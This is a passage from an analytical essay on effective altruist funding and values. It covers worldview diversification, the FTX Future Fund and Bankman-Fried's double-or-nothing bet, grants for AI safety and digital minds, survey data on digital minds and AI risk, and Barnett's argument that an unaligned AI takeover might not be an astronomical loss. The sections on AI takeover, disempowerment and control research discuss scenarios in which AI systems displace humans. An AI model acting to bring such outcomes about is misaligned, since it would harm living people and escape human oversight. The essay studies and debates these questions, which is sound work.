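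Bostrom's numbers would make the longtermist worldview far more than nine times as good. Karnofsky acknowledges that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, so the argument from diminishing returns doesn't work for someone who takes those numbers at face value. He doesn't, and once he allows for the chance that his whole way of calculating expected value is wrong, he tends to think that the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable in value. He says he finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally.

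Karnofsky also imagines people with different values bargaining before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more money must spend some of it on the causes the others care about most. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much by their own standards, and everyone else would do far better by theirs. Shulman and Bostrom appeal to a similar bargain for their 99.99% division, but Open Philanthropy could carry out Karnofsky's version alone, with money it already controlled.

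Worldview diversification is a rule for dividing a charitable budget. It doesn't forbid harming anyone, and Karnofsky thinks it unsuitable for small donors or people highly confident that one cause is best. But it lets a funder find total utilitarianism plausible without following it in all of its giving. Open Philanthropy later listed it among Karnofsky's ideas that remained central to its grantmaking. In March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organization still had to make some zero-sum budget decisions "across worldviews and funds".

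In September 2022, Karnofsky published a broader warning, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Effective altruists want to maximize the good, but they disagree about what it is and can't measure it reliably. Someone who maximizes one quantity without limit will sacrifice everything else for it, including things that may turn out to matter. Karnofsky recommended moderation and a plurality of values, and thought that most effective altruists already practiced them. Two months later, the movement's most prominent new donor lost his fortune. Karnofsky then wrote that he would make the essay's discussion of how to avoid these dangers less reassuring.

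### The FTX Future Fund

That donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The careers organization 80,000 Hours called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. In February 2022, his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its areas of interest included AI safety, preventing catastrophic pandemics, better institutions, relations between great powers and economic growth.

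Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund with a small team that included William MacAskill. According to the EA Forum's page *Nick Beckstead*, he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then overseen much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, he argued that what matters most in expectation is the general path along which humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction would affect that path, and so would improving a civilization that will survive anyway. The Future Fund was built around this outlook, which at Open Philanthropy had competed for money with global health and animal welfare.

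When a reader asked why the announcement left out non-human sentience, the team replied that it definitely counted non-human sentient beings as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally. It had written mainly about humanity because it saw the human trajectory as the main thing it could influence for the long-run benefit of "both humans and non-humans".

The fund granted around $100 million, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, before FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the whole team resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

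### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

Bankman-Fried had discussed his moral views with the economist Tyler Cowen that January, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). He agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, who judged acts by the pleasure and pain they cause. He also felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles by their average result, however widely the possible results vary.

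Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would take a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. The expected result of one round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one that exists now. Each further round multiplies the expected total by 1.02 again but cuts the chance that anything survives by almost half.

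| Rounds played | Chance that anyone is left | Earths if every round succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | About 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | About 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10²⁹ | 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Someone who ranks gambles by expected total welfare should accept every round. After 35 rounds the expected total has doubled, but almost all of that expectation comes from a one-in-17-billion chance. If the game never ends, the probability that anything survives is zero, even though each decision to continue looked like an improvement.

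Cowen objected that repeated play would gamble the world "into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". That outcome is possible after any fixed number of rounds, but not if the player never stops. He didn't say outright that he would play, and he asked how anyone could know that the offer was real. But he was willing to set such doubts aside, and he didn't reject risk neutrality in response to Cowen's objection.

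The case for taking the bet depends on both totalism and risk neutrality about total welfare. Totalism implies that two equally happy Earths are twice as good as one, but it doesn't determine how much risk to take to get the second. A totalist could consistently refuse to stake a good world on a coin toss. If a person instead ranked gambles by the expected square root of total welfare, a doubling would be worth the risk only when the chance of survival was above about 71%. Most people also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on their attitude to risk. The people on this Earth would gain nothing from the second one and would face a 49% chance of death in every round. On a person-affecting view, the bet is therefore a pure loss for them.

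Bankman-Fried said that a copy of Earth might not double the value if both Earths were in the same universe, because people from the first might eventually have settled the second planet anyway. This fits the astronomical waste argument because it counts the long-term future as part of the stake. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, that future is a totalist's main reason for caution. Cowen's bet removes that reason because winning would double the future as well as the planet.

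Earlier in the interview, Cowen had suggested that replacing people is cheaper than extending their lives, so a utilitarian could "grow utils more easily than save them". Bankman-Fried agreed and said this was why life-extension research didn't appeal to him much, though he granted that going without it would do people real harm. This is unusually direct evidence that a major funder thought new lives could make up for lost ones, but he was discussing human births, not digital minds. He also declined to endorse birth subsidies, partly because their effects would arrive about 25 years later and the next few decades might be crucial.

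When asked where he would give his next million dollars, Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian who was willing to discuss gambling the world, chose pandemic preparedness, to keep living people from dying of disease. He mentioned Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group, and disclosed that his brother was heavily involved in it. He also mentioned efforts to stockpile vaccines and detect new diseases early.

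### Grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million partway through the year |

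In August 2026, the organization committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. The organization also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after its staff first discussed the idea with him.

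Berger writes in the letter that the organization gave over $1 billion in 2025, so about a third went to AI safety. The letter's smaller AI figure, $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, covers only the technical safety team. Berger lists the organization's main achievements since its founding, including more than 100,000 lives saved through global health grants and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals.

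Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. Its 2026 estimates also include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation. Coefficient Giving would still account for more than half of the listed total. Many of these numbers are guesses based on public statements, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. For 2025, the bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving rather than $351 million, based on the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds.

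### Grants for digital minds

Funding for research on digital minds is far smaller. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several small areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not by default enter new ones in the near term. Its leaders felt they had taken on too much, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures decided not to fund that research. It became open to such proposals again in October 2025.

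For more than a year, the main funder of AI safety declined to pay even for research into whether AIs have interests. A donor trying to secure a future for vast digital populations would have had an obvious reason to support that research.

Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, took up some of the work in 2025, when they jointly invited applications through Longview's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes this as the field's first large-scale funding call. Afterwards, Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* sought donors for about $2.5 million of projects that Longview had vetted but could not yet fund. These projects included career support for researchers, studies of whether AI systems satisfy proposed indicators of consciousness, and a book tour for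 the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

Longview Philanthropy held another funding round in the summer of 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered project grants that would typically start between $50,000 and $2 million, research fellowships paying $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and stipends for people moving into the field. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone would pay for 80 projects at $2 million each. Longview has published no total for its grants on digital minds, so its public figures don't allow an exact comparison.

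In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), the foundation's staff explained what had changed since 2025. They called for more work on what it would mean for an AI to experience something as good or bad, which researchers have neglected in favor of whether AIs are conscious at all. They also gave more weight to trade between AI agents and to how society should respond if AIs have moral status, or if people come to believe they do.

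None of these programs has the stated aim of benefiting digital minds to the detriment of humans. Longview wants digital minds, if they exist, to "both flourish and promote human wellbeing". In its request, Longview warns that people could wrongly attribute moral status to AIs and suffer economic and psychological harm, and that excessive sympathy for AIs could block measures to reduce their risks. It also invites work on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that humans slowly lose influence as AIs take over more of the economy and government. Its ideal applicants would understand how their work affects the risk of an AI catastrophe.

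Some of the research could still lead to conclusions that disadvantage humans. Longview supports studies of the legal and political position of AIs. A researcher who found that digital minds deserved votes or a share of public money would face the conflicts that Shulman and Bostrom describe, whatever Longview had hoped for. But Longview says in its request that it is more interested in rigorous and open-minded work than in advocacy for a particular view.

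### What grants can reveal about motives

Donors, like researchers, can support the same AI safety project for very different moral reasons. The same is true of AI welfare grants, which a donor might make to help bring about trillions of happy minds or only to prevent cruelty to a few. When Coefficient Giving announced its expansion, it said that transformative AI may arrive soon, that the world isn't ready, and that organizations should start growing now in case much more philanthropic money arrives. It did not mention digital populations or total utilitarianism.

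A funder's whole budget is better evidence of its values than any single grant. Coefficient Giving has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on malaria, housing policy and hen welfare. Someone who fully accepted Bostrom's numbers and cared only about expected total welfare would struggle to justify that spending, so it is good evidence that the organization doesn't follow that theory alone. It isn't conclusive, because a strict longtermist could also support varied causes for their practical benefits. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that familiar causes help outsiders understand an unusual funder's values, make recruitment easier and attract other donors.

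Public lists of grants are also incomplete. The bulletin's compilers counted only Coefficient Giving's published grants and did not know how much it had given privately to AI safety. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors. Outsiders can check the stated aims of the programs these organizations advertise, but public records can't rule out that a private grant had a different purpose.

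## What surveys show about members' values

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for effective altruists. Since 2022 it has included one item closely related to digital populations. Respondents rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agree that "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences" or from those of other nonbiological entities.

### Answers to the digital minds item

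In 2022, 27% of respondents agreed with the survey item on digital minds and 43% disagreed, leaving about 30% neutral. Roughly 3,000 people answered that year's questions about which causes matter most, and the digital minds item was less popular than most of the other ideas they rated.

| Statement in the 2022 survey | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
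| Effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then more likely to have no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most expected value comes from digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |

The second statement is a strong form of longtermism. Since 46% accepted it and only 27% accepted the statement about digital minds, at least 19% of respondents were longtermists who did not agree that digital minds hold most of the future's expected value. A totalist who multiplies value by probability would find that combination hard to defend given Bostrom's figures. These respondents may doubt the figures, totalism, or multiplying value by probability, but the survey results don't show which.

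A member of the survey team later posted a second set of results in the EA Forum comments on Matthew Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written*. Barnett's post argues that longtermists are wrong to make human survival the main goal of AI policy.

| Group | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2022 | 27% | 43% |
| All respondents, later figures | 22.2% | 47% |
| Those who rank AI risk as a top priority, later figures | 36.6% | 29.6% |
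| The most engaged, later figures | 32.7% | 33.6% |

People who rank AI risk at the top are the only group here that leans toward agreement, though nearly two-thirds of them did not agree. They made up 35% of respondents in the 2024 survey. If the later figures come from that survey, about 14% of the other respondents agreed and about 56% disagreed.

### A mismatch between the figures

The later figures may not come from the 2024 survey. The comment dates them to "this year" and mentions asking the same question "last year", but the two main surveys with this item took place in 2022 and 2024. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the team's own report on 2024, based on about 1,850 respondents. In that report, average agreement with the digital minds item is about a tenth of a point higher than in 2022, whereas the posted figures show agreement falling by nearly five percentage points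 and disagreement rising by four.

An average can rise while fewer people agree if the remaining answers become less negative. Here that would take a very large shift, with the share who strongly disagree falling by about 19 percentage points, the share who strongly agree rising by as much, or some combination of the two. Yet "strongly disagree" was still one of the two most common answers in 2024.

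Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than 2.5 points. Counting people who skipped the item in only one set of figures wouldn't explain it either, because that would lower both agreement and disagreement. The later figures may describe a different or incomplete sample, but the mismatch remains unexplained. The surveys support a rough estimate that about a quarter of respondents agree and nearly half disagree, but they don't support any claim about a trend.

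### Who agrees

In 2022, respondents who agreed with the digital minds statement also tended to agree with the other three statements in the first table. Correlations between pairs of the four statements ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Respondents' average agreement with all four correlated at 0.55 with their preference for longtermist over near-term causes, and accounted for 30% of the variation in that preference. Men, younger people and those more involved in the movement were more likely to agree with the digital minds statement.

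Agreement with the four statements correlated with giving AI risk a high priority and global poverty a lower one. It correlated much less with how people rated biosecurity and nuclear security. This is odd if astronomical stakes draw people to AI safety, since a pandemic that killed everyone would lose the same future. A simpler explanation is that people who expect very powerful AI think both that it could be dangerous and that digital minds could become numerous, and neither belief requires total utilitarianism.

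The statement about risk neutrality is also narrower than it may seem, since it concerns the chance that a person's own efforts achieve nothing, as when a donor funds a research project that will probably fail. Someone could agree with it and still reject the bet that Cowen offered Bankman-Fried, which put the lives of everyone at risk.

### What agreement leaves open

The digital minds item combines a forecast with a value judgment. To agree, a respondent has to think that enough digital minds might exist and have experiences, and that those experiences would count for more in total than anything in biological lives. A committed totalist who believes that only living tissue can be conscious would disagree because they reject the forecast. A person who expects trillions of happy digital minds but sees no value in adding happy lives would also disagree, but because of the value judgment.

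Respondents who agree with the item have equally varied views. One may hope for a galaxy of uploaded humans, and another for hedonium. A third may think digital minds are very unlikely but agree because the item is about expected value. Someone who fears that most digital minds will suffer could agree or disagree, depending on whether they take "most value" to include bad experiences.

The item is only indirectly relevant to whether a mostly digital future would be better, and it does not cover taking resources from living humans.

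Respondents' views on spending are partial evidence of their values. In 2024, those who called themselves highly or considerably engaged would on average have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help humans. Most of the movement's core members evidently don't let one calculation about the far future decide how to divide resources. The averages may still include a few people who would give everything to the long term, since some respondents did give all the resources to a single category.

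The longtermist category was also ambiguous because its label included global catastrophic risks. Someone who worries about AI only because it might kill people now alive would probably have put AI safety there too. People who gave AI a high rating allocated almost twice as much to this category, but they weren't necessarily thinking about future generations.

Without better data, people in the movement often rely on impressions, and these conflict. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a long-running forum thread, Barnett asked in February 2024 why so few effective altruists wanted to speed AI up. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that, as he understood it, relatively few of them are "actual hardcore classic hedonist utilitarians". He suggested finding three who are and asking them. A commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written* thought that utilitarians commonly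 see nothing special about humans as a source of well-being but seldom say so. Another commenter there wrote that nobody believes human extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has offered informal estimates of how many people in AI would accept the replacement of humans, but no survey discussed here asked a large sample Kokotajlo's question.

### Alignment researchers

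Most respondents to the EA Survey don't work on AI. In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and a separate group of effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The *survey for alignment researchers* was anonymous and took 10 to 20 minutes, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. To be eligible, researchers had to have current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

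*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers two groups, about 125 researchers and about 250 effective altruists. About 18% of the researchers led or helped to lead an alignment organization.

AE Studio used a standard questionnaire that sorts moral attitudes into traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The researchers and the effective altruists both scored low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty, authority and social norms. Both groups valued compassion, but the effective altruists valued it significantly more. The researchers scored higher on liberty, which covers individual freedom and resistance to government control.

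None of these scales measures whether someone is a totalist. In the questionnaire, compassion means care for the vulnerable and concern for fairness, which a person can feel strongly for humans alone or for every possible mind. Alignment researchers and effective altruists gave noticeably different answers, which makes it harder to treat alignment researchers as simply effective altruists with technical skills. AE Studio reports no item on digital minds for either group.

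More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Someone who wanted to fill the world with digital minds as fast as possible would oppose that, but a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters far more than speed might not. The result is evidence that most of these researchers don't want to rush, but it doesn't show whether their concern is for living people or for a vast future population.

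About a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. Respondents had expected their peers to be much more favorable. A member of the EA Survey team disputed this picture of the movement. Among highly engaged respondents to the 2022 EA Survey, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to near-term ones.

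The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could rate every cause highly, while respondents to the EA Survey judged how many resources each cause deserved. AE Studio also left technical alignment researchers out of its sample of effective altruists, which removed many of the people most likely to put AI first. The EA Survey better represents the movement as a whole because it is much larger and includes those researchers.

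### Experts on digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed people who had thought much harder about digital minds. Their 67 respondents in February and March 2025 included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. Many had close ties to the communities this section covers. The 52 who rated their connection to at least one community active on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum gave a median rating of 7 on a seven-point scale.

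The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median probability of this happening was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Asked to assume that the first one arrives by 2040, the median respondent forecast that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within another ten years.

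Welfare capacity is how much a being can gain or lose, so a large figure may mean great happiness or great misery. Respondents expected the balance in the first decade to be only slightly positive, averaging 4.4 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly positive. One in five expected more bad than good. They mentioned suffering during training, monotonous work and owners who treat conscious systems as tools. A totalist who shared these doubts would have reason to delay digital minds for the minds' own sake.

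Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of 65 respondents thought it would be bad. The most common answer was 6, where 7 meant definitely good. Some supporters worried that digital minds might multiply so quickly that neither they nor humans would have enough compute, energy or space to flourish. Others feared that a temporary ban could become permanent and forfeit a great moral good.

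The moratorium result is the most useful survey result for judging what people want, because the question was about a policy instead of a ranking. The group surveyed takes enormous digital populations seriously, and most of its members preferred to wait. However, fifteen years is a trivial delay on a cosmic timescale, so a totalist could support the moratorium as easily as someone whose main concern is living humans. Respondents also did not have to choose between living humans and digital populations.

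At the end of the survey, Caviola and Saad invited participants to name any unusual views that might set their answers apart, and utilitarianism was among the views they listed. This suggests that at least one participant expected to be in the minority as a utilitarian, even in this group.

### Whether a world without humans counts as extinction

Another difficulty with polls about existential risk is that people disagree about what the bad outcome is. In 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on whether to focus on preventing extinction or on improving the future if extinction is avoided. Participants kept asking how to classify a future in which humans have died out and digital minds live on.

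An organizer proposed clarifying that the future should count as one without extinction if the digital minds were morally valuable. It would count as extinction if humans died out and an AI that was intelligent but not conscious or otherwise valuable took over. This rule closely follows Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which the survivors need not be human.

Another participant objected that the rule made a factual term depend on a moral judgment. Two people could agree about every event in a possible future and still disagree about whether it contained an extinction, and those who think there are no moral facts might never resolve the dispute. The participant also asked whether an almost entirely unconscious AI civilization would count as survival rather than extinction if one of its components had a little moral value. The participant preferred to sort futures with a typology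 MacAskill had suggested.

The objection is a strong one for anyone designing a poll. Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity, made up of 6% for successors that feel nothing and 4% for successors with good lives. The respondent would put the chance of human extinction at 10%, but the answer under the organizer's rule would be 6%, even though the forecast and the number of human deaths are the same. The rule counts the other 4% on the other side of the debate, though a participant can still call those futures terrible.

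A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders used human-centered wording. It went to attendees of the Centre for Effective Altruism's invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, 59 of whom allowed the organizers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

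| Future | Debate organizer's rule | Plain wording of the 2026 question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces them | Extinction | Counts |
| Unconscious AI replaces humans | Extinction | Counts |
| Digital minds with valuable lives replace humans | Not extinction | Counts |
| Humans survive but lose control for good | Not extinction | Counts |

Several leaders departed from the survey's plain wording. One would not call it disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but their considered preferences still had a major influence. Another made an exception for futures where people deliberately hand power to a successor species, even an artificial one, that keeps many human values. A third leader put the probability of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

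These comments are among the clearest signs in any of the surveys that some leading figures could accept a future without present-day humans. They come from a handful of people, and both exceptions require human preferences or values to last. Neither respondent endorsed killing anyone or taking what living people need. The comments also mean that the headline figure of 25% is not the group's estimate of human extinction or of a bad future.

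The summit also drew on a narrow part of the field. One critic guessed that the invited circle represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The critic also complained that organizers had circulated essays promoting some of the priorities that later proved popular in the survey. An organizer replied that many attendees had formed their views earlier.

The leaders mostly wanted new resources to go toward problems of human politics. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), this averaged +0.78. Work against takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, perhaps because it already receives so much. Work to improve the future beyond securing it averaged +0.51. One respondent included research on digital sentience in this last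 category, but the published averages don't separate support for digital minds from support for better human institutions.

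## Barnett's utilitarian case against delaying AI

Many people who want to slow AI down appeal to Bostrom's 2003 argument that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Matthew Barnett thinks they misapply it, because AIs that killed everyone would probably settle space themselves. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 EA Forum post, he asks how much a utilitarian should mind if the AIs that inherit the future are "unaligned", meaning they don't share human preferences.

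### The argument

That post and a later one about delay give an argument in five steps.

1. Advanced AIs will probably be moral patients. Barnett expects their minds to be at least as sophisticated as human ones, and most theories explain consciousness by the way a system processes information, which computers could share with animals.
2. An impartial utilitarian has no reason to favor humans as such.
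3. AIs that displaced humans would probably carry civilization on, because they would have goals of their own to pursue.
4. Human extinction caused by AI would therefore be terrible, but it would not be an astronomical loss. Eight billion people would die, and a vast and valuable civilization could still follow.
5. The usual case for delay needs the loss to be astronomical, since it treats even a small cut in the risk as worth almost any cost to people now alive. It must therefore rest on something besides utilitarianism, which Barnett takes to be a preference for the human species.

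Barnett says that extinction would be a "devastating tragedy" and that he doesn't want AIs to replace him or anyone else by force. He also grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs would feel nothing, or suffer, or have worse goals than humans. He objects that the usual case for delay leaves these premises out, and says he has seen few effective altruists defend them in writing. This criticism is based on his impression of a large, informal debate, and he admits that some people argue differently.

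He sums up his view of alignment and delay under three moral outlooks:

| Moral outlook | Work on alignment | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with longtermism | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, perhaps about neutral |
| Preserving the human species for its own sake | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| Concern for people alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

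Barnett rejects species preservation as arbitrary. He describes his own outlook as attachment to particular living people combined with impartial concern for whoever exists later. He supports useful alignment work and opposes a pause, both mainly for the sake of people alive now.

### What a pause would cost people now alive

If advanced AI could cure aging, some people would die because it was delayed. Barnett estimates that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to about a billion premature deaths. Elsewhere he calculates a lower figure of 680 million deaths over ten years, or 8.3% of everyone alive, based on about 68 million expected deaths a year. Even the lower figure assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, including deaths from accidents and deaths in places with few doctors, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

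Barnett compares this loss with the benefit of a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. In expectation, the pause saves 1% of the population but loses 8.3%. A two-year pause with the same effect would lose about 1.7%, still more than it saves. To break even, a pause has to lower the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. The commenter Barnett was answering agreed that a pause that lowered risk by less than about one point a year would be bad if future lives counted for nothing. But the commenter expected a real pause to do notably better, so the two disagreed about how fast safety research reduces risk.

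Barnett also relies on the economist Chad Jones, who modeled how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the wealth AI might bring. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving life. Suppose a year at today's living standard is worth 6 units of welfare and AI makes everyone 20 times richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, a year is then worth 9 units, and people should accept a risk of up to one in three. If welfare instead has a ceiling of 7 units, they should refuse any risk above about 14%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because they add years of welfare. Someone whose remaining life would double should accept a risk of up to 50%.

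Jones's one-in-three figure is a poor test for a pause, though Barnett uses it that way in the table above. It compares having AI with going without it, whereas a pause only postpones AI. Suppose the risk is 30% and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. The pause would save about 1.2 billion lives in expectation and lose at most 680 million, so people now alive should want it even though the risk is below one in three. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which also counts only existing people, waiting several years can likewise be the better choice. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help the living if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

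### How small a difference matters to a totalist

A commenter objected that Barnett had no evidence for treating an AI civilization as comparable in value to a human one. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilization might be far better or far worse, and that the right response is to suspend judgment.

A totalist who ranks options by expected value can't suspend judgment so easily. Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed assumes that space stays usable for about a billion years. On that assumption, a decade's delay wastes one part in 100 million of the future. If the delay lowers the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as a human-led future is expected to be more than about a millionth better than an AI-led one. If the AI-led future is expected to be better by any amount, the totalist has no reason to support the delay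 and some reason to welcome the takeover. "About neutral" describes only the very narrow range between these two cases.

The 680 million people who might die during a delay count for very little in this calculation. Barnett's utilitarian premises therefore remove, at most, a reason for delay. His case for speed also depends on giving living people more weight than a totalist would.

Barnett thinks that nobody should make decisions this large based on weak intuitions about distant civilizations. Many people would agree, but someone who reasons this way is no longer ranking options by expected total welfare, and so can't object when supporters of a pause don't rank them that way either.

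### Whether AIs would have good experiences

One objection is that humans certainly have experiences, while AIs may not. Barnett replies that many people regard octopuses as conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in the two lineages, it may be a common result of intelligence. Strange goals don't rule out feelings either. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

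Rohin, a commenter who works on AI alignment, argued that animals may be a special case. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to combine the two. AI developers mostly separate them. They train a system with gradient descent, which scores the system's errors and adjusts its internal settings from outside. The system never receives the score as an input, so it is hard to see how it could feel the score as pleasure or pain. Rohin gave something like this a 20% chance of being right and called the number very made up.

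Doubts about AI consciousness are a weaker reason to favor human control than they seem, because humans who kept control would also fill the economy with AIs. Barnett expects that whether those AIs were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious ones did the work more cheaply, and the same pressure would exist in an economy run by unaligned AIs. To favor human control, a utilitarian needs some reason to think that humans would create more good experiences than unaligned AIs would.

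The same point weakens one of Barnett's arguments. He imagines an opponent who is certain that humans are conscious but only 70% confident that AIs are, and replies that AIs might produce more value from the same matter or energy. If they produced twice as much, their expected value would be 1.4 times that of humans. But humans in control could build those efficient minds too, so their efficiency supports creating digital minds but not letting unaligned ones take over.

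A further worry is that an AI indifferent to suffering could build enormous numbers of worker systems that feel pain, if pain made them work better. Pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behavior. Humans have empathy and might refuse to build such systems. But Barnett points out that when people deliberately create conscious creatures, they mostly do it for some other purpose, such as food. Factory farming is strong evidence that empathetic beings can tolerate suffering on a huge scale. Some humans do campaign against it, but nobody knows whether anyone in an AI civilization would.

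### Re-rolled values

A utilitarian might want humans in charge because at least a few of them are utilitarians. Rohin illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose that a million different values would fit humanity's general moral concepts, and that humans actually hold 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of these 1,000 values a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI has 1,000 values drawn at random from the million. Utilitarianism has a one-in-1,000 chance of being among them, and would then get a weight of one in 1,000, so its expected weight is one in a million, which is 99.9% lower than with the aligned AI.

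Barnett denies that AIs' values would be random, because AIs learn from human writing and developers shape them to be helpful and kind. He also thinks that creating good experiences is a simple goal that many conscious beings might arrive at by themselves. Since few humans are utilitarians, AIs wouldn't have to care much about total welfare to match them. Most people also hold values that conflict with maximizing total welfare. They protect wilderness that could be used for data centers running happy minds, and they increasingly choose small families. Barnett guessed in the discussion that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average person.

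Rohin was unsure whether utilitarianism is a historical accident among humans, and said the model didn't reflect a firm view on that. But pleasure, pain and empathy seem to be part of why some people become utilitarians, and an AI might lack all of them. A contributor to another forum discussion suggested that impartial concern could have evolved in stages. Early humans would have helped their relatives, then people who returned favors, then anyone who might hear about their reputation, and eventually some would have extended the habit to strangers who could do nothing for them. This account is speculative, but it gives a reason to doubt that a mind with a different history would develop the same concern.

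Barnett eventually agreed that there are weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs, but denied that there are strong ones. A totalist needs only weak reasons to favor delay. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance that a human-led future would be twice as good as an AI-led one, and a 49% chance of the reverse. The human-led future is then about 1.3% better in expectation, which is thousands of times the difference needed to justify the decade-long delay described above.

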